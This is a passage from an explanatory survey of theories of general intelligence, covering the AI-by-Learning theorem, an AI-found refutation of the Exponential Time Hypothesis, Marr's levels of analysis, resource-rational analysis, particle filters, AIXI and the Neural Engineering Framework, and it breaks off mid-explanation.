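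According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has also suggested that the theorem is more relevant to people because it covers only distributions that an efficient program can generate. This restriction excludes some strange distributions, but it still allows the outputs of a hash function and strings of nonsense that no human would write. The 2026 restatement relies on the theorem without answering the objection, which still looks decisive.

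Even a repaired theorem might not rule out AGI, because it would apply only to systems that behave like people. A chess program that always finds the best move will often play moves that no human would consider. An AI system could likewise do the full range of human cognitive tasks without doing them the way people do. For now, the performance of trained systems on unfamiliar tasks is a better guide to what learning can achieve than the theorem is.

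### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems overturned a famous assumption about hard problems. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every method for solving 3-SAT with n switches takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, describes an algorithm from OpenAI whose running time is roughly

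2^(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to make ETH false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both companies had their results checked in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed in November.

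Many claims about how long other problems take to solve assumed ETH, including one about finding the largest group of members in a network who are all directly connected to each other. Those claims have lost their support, though the problems may still be just as hard. Hirahara mentions earlier results by Rahul Ilango on problems closely related to Perfect-vs-Chance that also assumed ETH. A version of the AI-by-Learning theorem based on those results would have lost its support in October.

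The theorem itself is unaffected, because Hirahara's result establishes NP-hardness without assuming ETH. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be efficiently reduced to it, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't change that. The new algorithms also don't settle P versus NP, since their running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

The refutation of ETH makes it harder to say how intractable AI-by-Learning is. NP-hardness suggests that no polynomial-time method exists, but it doesn't rule out one that takes, say, n^(log₂ n) steps. When n is 1,000, such a method would take about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for one that takes 2ⁿ. ETH would have helped to rule out some of the faster methods. Researchers can still make weaker assumptions, for example that 3-SAT takes at least 2^√n steps, because the formula for the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows much faster than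 that.

None of this makes learning or anything else faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm would do better than trying every setting only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

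## Whether the three levels can be studied separately

Much of the dispute between the two routes depends on how tightly Marr's three levels are coupled. If they are only loosely coupled, as Marr thought, psychologists can work out how people think without knowing anything about neurons, and engineers can run the result on whatever chip suits them. If they are tightly coupled, neither route would work alone, because a theory of thinking that ignores the brain will probably be wrong, and a chip that copies neurons without a theory of what they compute will probably be useless.

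This question is separate from whether a conventional computer could run the brain's algorithms. It probably could, but researchers first have to find those algorithms, and they disagree about where to look.

### Marr's case for starting with the problem

Marr wanted researchers to begin at the computational level. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Someone who understands aerodynamics knows what a wing has to do and can then make sense of its feathers.

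Marr's work on edges in images is a good example. Suppose the brightness along one row of an image is 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50. For each inner point, we add the two neighbours and subtract twice the point's own value. The results are 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0. The sign changes between the points with brightness 20 and 40, where the brightness rises fastest, so the edge is there. Marr also blurred the image to reduce noise. Near the end of *Vision*, he sets out three versions of this operation: a formula, a piece of the retina that he believed did roughly the same thing, and a silicon chip that Graham Nudd built at Hughes Research Laboratories. The cells and the circuits look nothing alike, and without the formula it would be hard to see that they do the same job.

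Marr then asks whether the levels are really independent and answers "Not really". The computational theory depends only on the task. But Marr and Poggio held in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* that the choice of mechanisms depends on the available hardware, and the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a paper on AI consciousness, express the levels as two mappings:

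g: implementation → algorithm

h: algorithm → computation

Many algorithms can perform the same computation, and many kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm. A full description of the hardware therefore determines which algorithm it is running, but a description of the computation is compatible with many algorithms. For example, a list can be sorted with bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps any pair in the wrong order, or with merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them. For 1,000 names, bubble sort needs up to about 500,000 comparisons and merge sort at most about 9,000. At one comparison a second, a person sorting cards by hand would take nearly six days with bubble sort and two and a half hours with merge sort.

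But on a machine that can compare 500 neighbouring pairs at once, a version of bubble sort finishes in 1,000 rounds. A simple merge sort takes about 2,000 because its last step goes through the whole list in order. The brain has billions of slow units working at the same time, so it is more like this machine than like the person with the cards. A theorist who knows only that the task is sorting cannot tell which algorithm to expect.

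### Lengyel, Pillow and the owl

The University of Cambridge hosted a debate on Marr's framework at an event called "David Marr – 50 years on", and the *Journal of Physiology* published both sides in 2024. Máté Lengyel defended the framework in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience* (2024). Mueller and Palmer, in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, describe Lengyel's approach as pluralistic and building on Marr's original insight. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also defend the levels, without treating them as isolated from one another. Knowing the task narrows the search for algorithms, and knowing the hardware rules out those it cannot run.

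Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, criticises Marr for favouring the computational level over the other two, but accepts that starting there can work for fairly simple problems, such as locating a sound.

A sound from the left reaches the left ear first. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain measures the delay with a row of neurons, each of which fires when signals from both ears arrive together. Fibres from the left ear run along the row in one direction and fibres from the right ear in the other, so each neuron has a different pair of travel times. If the ears are 20 centimetres apart and a sound reaches the left one 0.3 milliseconds early, the signals meet at the neuron whose path from the left ear takes 0.3 milliseconds longer than its path from the right. When that neuron fires, it indicates that the sound came from about 30 degrees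 to the left. In 1988 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi reported such delay lines in the owl's brain stem.

This success was only partly top-down, though. The geometry of the head explains why the delay is worth measuring. To work out how it could be measured, Jeffress relied on a property of the hardware, the time nerve signals take to travel.

Marr's approach did much worse on recognising objects. He planned to go from edges and blobs to a "2½-D sketch", which records how far away each visible surface is and which way it faces, and from there to three-dimensional models of objects. Pillow calls these ideas dead ends of computer vision, and networks trained on large sets of pictures have overtaken them. One reason is that nobody can define a chair as precisely as a shopper can define a correct bill.

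In *Marr's vision*, written 25 years after Marr's book, Glennerster recalls an early reviewer's prediction that Marr's principles would be vindicated even if none of his detailed hypotheses survived. Writing before deep learning took over computer vision, Glennerster thought that most researchers had indeed stopped questioning the division into levels. The division can survive the failure of one set of theories, but the advice to start at the top level is harder to defend when its best-known application failed.

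Pillow also lists discoveries that came from data and nobody had predicted by thinking about the task. One is the grid cell, a neuron near the hippocampus that fires whenever an animal is at one of many points that form a regular triangular grid across the floor. Another is hippocampal replay, in which cells that fired in sequence as an animal moved along a path fire in sequence again while it rests.

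Researchers discovered grid cells first, but needed a theory to explain why an animal would have them. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, cite later models that explain the cells' firing pattern by the task of keeping track of position, together with limits on energy and the fact that firing rates cannot go below zero.

### Merging levels and adding new ones

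Marr's separation of levels suits digital computers, since a programmer can compare sorting methods without thinking about transistors. Pillow doubts that it suits brains. He quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said that Marr must be wrong if "the connection is the computation". Resource-rational analysis also makes the top two levels harder to separate, because it makes the best solution depend on how much computation the mind can do.

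As Pillow reports, Corey Maley argued in 2021 that algorithm and implementation collapse into a single level in analogue computers. The leaky neuron lends this view some support, because a digital chip simulates it by following a list of steps, while an analogue chip uses a leaking capacitor and follows no such list. However, the same equation describes both devices, and an engineer can replace one with the other. The analogue chip therefore still has a description above the hardware level, even if that description isn't a list of steps.

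Pillow's remaining complaint is that three is an arbitrary number. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, has five levels: evolution, learning and development, computation, algorithms, and physical parts. Poggio, who had worked with Marr, put learning above computation because someone who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can build one without understanding the algorithm it ends up using. This is a good description of how deep learning succeeded. However, Poggio also wrote in the paper, dated May 2012, that deep networks were "likely to be just a distraction", a few months before a deep network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin.

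Poggio also includes objections from colleagues. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is just another learning algorithm. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, which would mean applying Marr's three levels twice, once to how a system learns and once to what it has learned.

Nishihara's suggestion clears up a common confusion about neural networks. For the DQN, the network that learned to play Atari games, Hamrick and Mohamed place maximising reward at the computational level, temporal-difference learning at the algorithmic level, and the network's design at the level of implementation. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that this describes how the network learns, but not what it represents or does once trained. Without methods for interpreting the network's internals, researchers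 can say only that its representations are lists of numbers and its algorithm is to run the network.

### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

Pillow thinks that neuroscientists facing hard problems should often look carefully at data before they theorise. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much neuroscientists can learn from data. They chose the MOS 6502, the 1970s processor used in the Apple I, and simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They could record everything the chip did, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Because engineers already understood the chip, Jonas and Kording could also compare their results with the right answer.

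Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain, so Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time. A little under half of the removals made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games from starting. Some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors did simple jobs, such as helping to add digits, that happened to matter for that game, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Other transistors seemed to be tuned to the brightness of the latest point on the screen, as neurons in the visual system can be, although their connection with brightness was very indirect. A statistical summary of the whole chip's activity picked out the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, which the researchers could recognise because they knew the design. The methods revealed plenty of structure but did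 not show how the chip processes information.

A processor is a particularly hard case because it runs different games on the same transistors by changing the program, whereas a brain stores much of what it has learned in its connections. But researchers have met similar problems with real nervous systems. He and colleagues note that the full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour. Decoders are programs that use brain activity to work out, for example, what a person is seeing. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that they reveal "aspects of the product, but not the process of brain computation".

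### Which details of the brain affect its algorithms

Whittington and Dorrell think the brain's algorithms depend heavily on its biology, but only on a few details. They distinguish details that restrict which algorithms can run from those that are only needed to run them. In a computer, the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but does not restrict which programs can run, while a shortage of memory does. They argue that limits on energy and the lack of negative firing rates restrict the brain's algorithms in the same way as a shortage of memory restricts programs.

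For example, suppose two neurons have to carry two unrelated quantities, a and b, each varying evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron carries one quantity, adding 1 to its firing rate keeps the rate from going below zero. The neurons could instead carry the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, but then each rate would need 1.41 added. If energy use grows with the square of the firing rate, the mixed arrangement uses 75 percent more energy. A brain that saves energy should therefore tend to have neurons with separate, recognisable functions, and many brain areas do have such neurons.

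Energy can also affect the choice of algorithm. Devon Jarvis and colleagues trained a network to sort four points into two classes. No straight line could separate the classes in two dimensions, but a third coordinate differed between them by a set distance. The network relied on that coordinate and needed only two neurons when the distance was large, but used four neurons, one for each point, when it was small. Jarvis and colleagues attributed the switch to how quickly the network learned each solution, but Whittington and Dorrell show that the difference in energy use between the two solutions would also produce it.

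More tentatively, they suggest that spikes, dendrites, ion channels and the rules for changing synapses usually have less influence on the algorithm. They admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", and their best examples concern navigation and memory. If they are right, spikes are unlikely to be the source of intelligence. Cognitive modellers would need some neuroscience but not brain-like hardware, because an ordinary program can forbid negative activity and penalise energy use while training a network on a GPU.

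Researchers can only decide which details matter by comparing models with and without them. *Levels of biological plausibility* similarly argues that researchers should settle claims about plausibility by choosing between models, not by appealing to whichever level they regard as the "true" biology.

### The levels inside a language model

Researchers can inspect and alter every part of a language model if they have its weights, which makes it easier to study than a brain. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) collects findings at each of Marr's levels.

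At the computational level, analysis starts with the task that a language model first trains on, which is predicting the next token. This suggests that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should not matter. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17 percent of the time if the answer was 29, which people probably write less often. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may not share this weakness, but researchers had predicted it from the training task without looking inside the network.

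For the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues describe tests borrowed from psychology, in which models that accept images had to find one object among others. The models easily found an object that stood out, such as a red circle among blue ones. They did worse when only a combination of features distinguished the target, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles, and worse still as more objects were added. People show a similar pattern. A likely explanation is that the models process many objects at once and represent their colours and shapes with shared features, which interfere with one another.

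At the implementation level, researchers replace the activity in one part of a network and check whether the output changes, a method called activation patching. This method helped them identify induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Tomaso Poggio" and the word "Tomaso" appears again, an induction head makes "Poggio" a more likely next word. Induction heads help a model learn from examples in its prompt.

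An induction head consists of particular weights, so it is a physical part of the network, but it is also a step in the procedure. Ku and colleagues accept that this makes algorithm and implementation hard to separate in neural networks. The network and the chip are much easier to separate, since the same weights give practically the same answers on any processor that can run them. Marr and Poggio's original four levels, which separate mechanisms from hardware, therefore fit better than the famous three, as they do for spiking networks simulated on GPUs. The algorithm in a trained network is closely tied to the pattern of connections and only loosely tied to what the machine is made of. A cognitive modeller therefore has good reason to care about how networks learn and represent things, but less reason to care which chip they run on.

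## From computational theory to algorithm

A computational theory doesn't specify how anyone could find the best answer to a problem, and finding it can be extremely hard. For example, people learning new categories have to sort objects into groups. There are only five ways to group three objects, but there are 115,975 ways to group ten, as Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro point out in *Rational approximations to rational models* (2010). Bayes' rule gives each grouping a probability, but nobody could work through every grouping of the things in a kitchen.

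An engineer who wants to build a humanlike mind needs to know the steps that a mind could carry out, and cognitive scientists have developed several methods for getting from a computational theory to those steps.

### Rational analysis

John Anderson, who developed ACT-R, set out rational analysis in 1990. It assumes that the mind is well adapted to its environment, so the best solution to a problem should be a good guide to what people do. *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) lists Anderson's six steps. The researcher specifies the goal, models the environment, makes as few assumptions as possible about the mind's computational limits, derives the best behaviour, compares it with experimental results, and tries again if the predictions are wrong.

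Anderson applied this to memory. The goal is to have useful facts available, and facts that someone has needed often or recently are more likely to be needed again. The only limit he assumed is that checking a memory takes effort. Suppose that finding the right fact is worth 10 times the effort of checking one memory. The mind should check the most promising memories first and stop when the next one has less than a 10 percent chance of being useful. Memories should therefore get harder to recall as they go unused, because the chance of needing them falls. ACT-R's activation equation is based on this analysis.

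The analysis explains why people forget, but not how a brain keeps track of what it is likely to need. The third step is also awkward, because Anderson's method has no rule for when to stop revising, so a researcher can keep adding limits until the model fits. Griffiths and colleagues would rather leave limits out of the computational theory and add them afterwards, so that researchers can see how far people fall short of the ideal and which limits might explain the shortfall.

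### Charging for computation

Their own method, resource-rational analysis, has four steps:

1. State the problem and its ideal solution, ignoring the cost of computation.
2. Choose a family of algorithms that approximate the solution, by specifying the basic operations available to the mind and what each one costs.
3. Find the algorithm in that family with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
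4. Compare its predictions with human behaviour, and revise the problem or the operations.

The trade-off in the third step is:

Value of c = E[reward from the action that looks best after c] − cost(c)

Here c is a series of mental operations, and E is the average over their possible outcomes. Thinking is worthwhile only if it might lead to a better action and the improvement is worth more than the time and energy spent thinking. If computation takes no time or energy, the best c gives the ideal solution from the first step.

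Suppose a person has to choose between two options, and everything they know implies that the first is right with a probability of 0.7. An ideal reasoner would always choose the first option and be right 70 percent of the time. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, consider someone who can't calculate the 0.7 but can imagine possible situations, each of which favours the first option with that probability. The person imagines k of them (k samples) and goes with the majority. If q is the chance that the majority favours the first option, then:

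Accuracy = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

With one sample, q is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.58. With three, q is the chance that at least two favour the first option, which is 0.784, and accuracy rises to 0.61. Five samples give an accuracy of 0.63, and accuracy approaches 0.70 as the number of samples grows.

How many samples are worth taking depends on how long they take. Suppose the person answers questions like this for an hour. Each sample takes a second, and reading the question and giving an answer takes another 20 seconds:

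| Samples per question | Chance of being right | Questions answered | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 180 | 90 |
| 1 | 58% | 171 | 99 |
| 3 | 61% | 157 | 96 |
| 5 | 63% | 144 | 91 |
| 51 | 70% | 51 | 35 |

One sample is best, even though three or five would give a better answer to each question. But this depends on the stakes. If each wrong answer cancelled out a right one, the best number would be seven. Vul and colleagues averaged over all possible probabilities and found that, even with this penalty, one sample was best whenever acting took less than ten times as long as sampling.

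Someone who takes one sample will choose the first option 70 percent of the time. Psychologists have long known that people often do this. They call it probability matching and have usually considered it irrational. If people do it to save time, they should take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this in 25 earlier studies by estimating the number of samples from how far people's choices went beyond matching. The estimates tended to be higher in studies with higher stakes (a correlation of 0.61). This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the studies also differed in many other ways.

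A researcher can then replace an operation with a more realistic one. Drawing even one sample from the right distribution can be very hard, so a mind might start from a guess and improve it in small steps. Suppose the guess is 100 units too low, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap on average, and the effort of a step is justified only if it closes at least 2 units. The sixteenth step closes about 2.1 units, but the seventeenth would close only 1.9, so the mind should stop after 16 steps, with its answer still about 19 units too low.

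Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a bias like this in people, who start from a number they have just thought of and don't adjust it enough. Griffiths and colleagues argue that the bias may be a sensible response to the time and effort that thinking takes. An advantage of the method is that it gives one explanation for errors that might otherwise each need their own.

### Sampling as a mental process

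Statisticians use Monte Carlo methods when an exact calculation would take too long. They draw random samples from a probability distribution and work with those instead of the whole distribution. More samples give a closer approximation, and the calculation can stop at any time and still give some answer. Both features make these methods attractive as theories of thought.

Some human judgments do look like samples. Vul and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to make predictions such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best Bayesian prediction, but individual answers were spread out in much the same way as the probabilities of the possible times, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. Other studies found that several guesses from the same person have independent errors,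 as samples would, so the spread may not be due only to some people knowing more about baking than others.

A particle filter is a Monte Carlo method for data that arrive one piece at a time. Each particle is one complete guess, which in category learning is a guess about how to group all the objects seen so far. When a new object arrives, the particle keeps its existing groups and either adds the object to one of them or starts a new group. Suppose the probabilities are 60 percent for group A, 30 percent for group B and 10 percent for a new group. A filter with one particle chooses at random with those probabilities. A filter with 100 particles keeps 100 guesses, of which about 60 put the object in A. Guesses that fit later objects badly tend to be dropped.

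Anderson's own model of category learning used a simpler algorithm, which also kept only one guess but always chose the most probable group, A in this example. Sanborn and colleagues compared this algorithm with particle filters, using an experiment by Anderson and Michael Matessa in which 40 people studied 16 objects with four features. The first eight objects emphasised two of the features for half the people and the other two features for the rest. Afterwards, everyone saw all 16 objects on a sheet of paper and divided them into two equal groups. The ideal Bayesian answer does not depend on the order of the objects, but 62.5 percent of people grouped them by a feature that the early ones had emphasised.

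| | Grouped by an early feature |
|---|---|
| People | 62.5% |
| Anderson's algorithm | 100% |
| Particle filter, 1 particle | 63% |
| Particle filter, 100 particles | 52% |

A filter with one particle keeps a single early guess and cannot revise it, so the order of the objects matters. With 100 particles, some of the guesses usually fit the later objects, and the effect of order almost disappears. People's results closely matched those of the single particle, but with only 40 people, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The result is strong evidence against Anderson's algorithm but can't reliably distinguish one particle from 100.

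Another set of experiments gives better evidence for choosing groups at random. People learned two categories, each with an outlier that looked more like the other category's members. They usually got the outliers wrong at first and right later. In a sample of 100 runs, Anderson's algorithm always put an outlier in the same group as it had the first time. The single particle sometimes moved an outlier into a group of its own and then began to classify it correctly, at a different point in each run, which resembled how individual people learned. The single particle also fitted the data better than Anderson's algorithm at all 80 combinations of settings that Sanborn and colleagues tried.

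Sanborn and colleagues arrived at a single particle by comparing algorithms with data, not by calculating how many particles would be worth the computation. *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis* (Icard, 2014) used simulations to show that an analysis that accounts for the mind's limits can reproduce their findings.

### When no feasible algorithm exists

Some computational theories describe a function that no mind could compute. Many theories of perception, language, reasoning and planning describe NP-hard functions, so the time needed to compute them probably grows too fast for a mind to cope with large inputs. *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (van Rooij, 2015) argues that theorists should treat this intractability as a reason to revise the theory.

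The theory may still be nearly right, describing correctly what people do in the situations they can handle but also covering situations they can't. The theorist should then look for restrictions that make the problem tractable and check whether people's abilities have the same limits. For example, working out the probable causes of an event is NP-hard if the causes can be connected in any way, but easy if nothing has more than one direct cause. If people reason well when nothing has more than one direct cause and badly when the causes are heavily interconnected, the restricted theory is probably better.

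Guerzhoy later used much the same idea against van Rooij and colleagues' theorem about AGI. For cognitive theories, van Rooij sees the boundary between tractable and intractable problems as useful information about how general a human or artificial mind with limited resources can be.

Sampling does not remove the need for such restrictions. Vul and colleagues acknowledge an argument by Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij that even adequate approximations to Bayesian inference can take too long. This difficulty does not appear in the example with two options because the example assumes that each sample takes one second and comes from exactly the right distribution. If the problem is intractable, at least one of those assumptions must be false for some inputs.

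### The architecture as a limit

An algorithm that is feasible for a computer may still be impossible for a human mind. Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, object that Monte Carlo theories leave out how the mind produces its samples. They compare "people sample" to "problem-solving is search", since both are broad descriptions that fit many algorithms and don't specify the structure or limits of the mechanisms involved.

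Cooper and Peebles want theorists to start from a cognitive architecture such as ACT-R, which specifies the available operations and how long they take. Suppose each sample is a memory, and recalling one takes 0.7 seconds. ACT-R can recall only one memory at a time, so someone who answers within two seconds can have used at most two samples. An algorithm that needs 20 samples would take at least 14 seconds, which rules it out even if it predicts the answers well.

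The architecture may even supply the sampling mechanism. ACT-R's activation equation combines a memory's past use with its fit to the current situation, and these work somewhat like the prior and the evidence in Bayes' rule. Cooper and Peebles describe this mechanism as essentially the same as an existing Monte Carlo method in which people recall similar examples and weight them by how well they fit, though nobody had proved the two equivalent.

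A related approach, computational rationality, begins with a full architecture and looks for the best program that can run on it. This makes the second step of resource-rational analysis less arbitrary, but only if the architecture is right. Researchers disagree about basic features of the architecture. ACT-R and Soar, for example, differ on whether working memory has a size limit. Cooper and Peebles accept that an architecture does not usually determine a single algorithm for a task.

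### AIXI

All these methods need a statement of the problem, which is hard to give for general intelligence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Marcus Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess, but not to drive a car, because nobody has defined the problem of driving precisely enough. He suggests defining the whole AI problem through an ideal agent called AIXI.

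The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and then acts again. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. It does not know what kind of world it is in, but it assumes that some computer program determines what happens. AIXI considers every program that fits its experience so far, and gives more weight to shorter ones. It then follows the policy p (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest value of:

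V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(p, q)

The sum covers all programs q that fit the agent's experience. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(p, q) is the future reward that policy p would earn if q were the real world.

Suppose an agent has pressed the left of two buttons three times and got a reward each time. A 10-bit program that fits is "left always gives a reward", and a 15-bit one is "left gives a reward three times, then only right does". The first gets 32 (2⁵) times as much weight. If these were the only candidates and the agent had one press remaining, it would press left. If it had more presses remaining and got no reward from the next press on the left, the first program would no longer fit, and the agent would switch to the right.

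AIXI is a computational theory in Marr's sense, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". The remaining choice, of programming language, can matter a great deal because it affects the lengths of programs and therefore the agent's starting assumptions about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a bad choice that makes the agent start out strongly believing that it will never get another reward if it departs from a particular policy, so it never departs from that policy and never discovers its mistake.

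AIXI is also uncomputable, which is a stricter limit than intractability. To use the formula, an agent would have to know which of infinitely many programs fit its experience. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. A computer can get closer to the right answers by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close it is. If the brain's activity is computable, people don't compute AIXI either, so human general intelligence doesn't require it.

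### Computable versions

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most time t to choose each action. These programs are possible agents, not possible worlds, and each one proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will get. AIXItl first searches for proofs that programs never overestimate their reward. Then, each time it has to act, it runs all the programs with such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate.

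The time needed for each action is of the order of t × 2^l. There are roughly 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, which is about the length of 12 characters of text. If each took a millionth of a second, running them one after another would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, or three million times the age of the universe, and every extra bit of program length would double that. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives a separate time for the initial search, which slightly more than doubles with each extra bit in the maximum proof length.

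Hutter shows that AIXItl is, in a formal sense, at least as intelligent as any other agent within the same limits of time and length. But the guarantee covers only programs with a short enough proof that they never overestimate their future reward. A neural network might perform very well and still be excluded because no one can prove this about it. The result shows that a computable version of AIXI exists, but it doesn't give engineers a practical way to build one.

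In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published a more practical approximation, which *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) cites as an example of such work. It considers only models that predict the next bit of experience from a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs. It still gives simpler models more weight, and a mathematical shortcut lets it combine a huge number of them without going through them one by one. It plans by sampling possible futures and exploring the promising ones further. It learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simple kind of poker and a version of Pac-Man with a limited view, without being given the rules.

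This is a good example of how to turn an ideal into a working algorithm, but most of the generality is lost. The models cannot represent a rule that depends on anything before the recent bits they use. The definition of AIXI also doesn't specify this class of models, so someone had to choose it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, treats ideal agents of this kind as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. This is more modest than using them as a blueprint, and probably better.

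### Whether a theory of AGI has to describe an algorithm

AIXI's problems suggest that a useful theory of AGI must account for limited time and memory. Much of what is interesting about intelligence is how it manages within those limits, so a theory that assumes them away leaves out a large part of what it was supposed to explain. A "glass-box" theory, one that makes clear why a system works, would have to be at the algorithmic level. It would describe an algorithm, or a template for many algorithms, that can solve general problems with realistic resources.

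Nobody has a computational theory of AGI. The most generally capable algorithms are large trained networks, and people can't follow most of what happens inside them. Even a full explanation of one network would not be enough, because a theory of AGI should describe what all generally intelligent systems have in common. It isn't obvious what form that description would take.

General systems make this harder because they can invent algorithms for themselves. A person can learn Bayes' rule or a way of sorting cards from a book, so neither has to be built into the brain. Sampling may be built in, or people may learn to think of a few examples because this works well in many situations. The order effects in category learning are consistent with both explanations. The difference matters for building an AGI, because a system that could discover sampling by itself would not need it built in.

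The argument is convincing about what understanding AGI would require, but weaker as advice on building it, since developers have made their most general systems without a glass-box theory. The ideal is still useful once we account for the limits. In the two-option example, we could not have judged what using one sample gained or lost without knowing that the best possible accuracy was 70 percent.

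### Many algorithms for one theory

The greatest weakness of all these methods is that a computational theory almost never leads to a single algorithm. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, note that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation, and hope to narrow the choice by assuming that the mind uses its resources well. This helps, but researchers can judge what counts as "well" only relative to the operations they have chosen.

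In the hour of questions, for example, one sample was best because the mind's only operation was imagining a situation, which took one second. Suppose the mind could also calculate the exact probability in three seconds. It would then be right 70 percent of the time and get about 110 right answers an hour, so sampling would no longer be best. The mathematics of the trade-off cannot show which operations the brain has.

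Even within one family of algorithms, there are many options. A particle filter can have one particle or a million, and it can use different rules for when to replace bad guesses with copies of better ones. Abbott and Griffiths, in *Exploring the Influence of Particle Filter Parameters on Order Effects*, studied how such settings change the effect of the order of evidence in causal learning.

Fitting human data does not necessarily show which algorithm people use. Cooper and Peebles describe an experiment in which people diagnosed virtual patients by asking about symptoms, and learned from feedback which symptoms went with which disease. Richard Cooper and two colleagues compared a Bayesian model, a model that learned associations, and one that tested hypotheses. All three reproduced the main results once the researchers had added suitable limitations. The Bayesian model needed particular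 priors and a confirmation bias. The associative model needed strong negative initial associations and some random noise, and the hypothesis-testing model needed a memory that faded. Anyone who had tested only the Bayesian model might have concluded that people used Bayesian inference.

Language models provide another warning, because systems built very differently can show the same pattern in their answers. When people estimate the same probability several times, their answers vary most when the average is near the middle of the scale. Sampling would explain this, since the proportion of heads in ten tosses varies most when the coin is fair. But Ku and colleagues report the same pattern in GPT-4, along with similar violations of the laws of probability. GPT-4 may have learned something like sampling or picked up the pattern from human writing.

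*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* uses machine learning to find the best decision strategies automatically, for problems in which people gather information about several gambles before choosing one. The third step of resource-rational analysis then depends less on a researcher's ingenuity. In the second step, someone must still decide what counts as a single mental operation and how much time or effort it takes. Reaction times can help in estimating this, but they measure the total time for a task, and many different combinations of operations can add up to the same total.

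## From algorithm to neurons and chips

Someone who has chosen an algorithm still has to find connection weights that make spiking neurons carry it out. They can train a network on examples or calculate the weights from the algorithm itself, much as a compiler turns a program into machine instructions. The best-known method for calculating the weights is the Neural Engineering Framework (NEF), which Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson set out in 2003. It lets a cognitive modeller describe a mental process in ordinary mathematics and then run it on simulated neurons or a neuromorphic chip.

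### From a number to spikes and back

The framework starts with how a group of neurons can represent a quantity x, which may be a single number or a list of numbers (a vector). Neuron i fires at the rate

aᵢ = G(αᵢ eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The encoder eᵢ is the direction of change in x that makes the neuron fire more. When x is a single number, eᵢ is either +1 or −1. The gain αᵢ sets how strongly the neuron responds, the bias bᵢ is a constant background current, and G turns the total input into a firing rate. *Point Neurons with Conductance-Based Synapses in the Neural Engineering Framework* (2017) explains that modellers can choose the encoder, gain and bias at random, which gives the group a useful variety of responses.

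Take two simplified neurons and a number x between −1 and 1. Neuron A fires 100x times a second when x is positive, and neuron B fires −100x times a second when x is negative. Otherwise they are silent. To read x back, the modeller multiplies each rate by a decoder, dᵢ, and adds up the results:

x̂ = Σ aᵢ dᵢ

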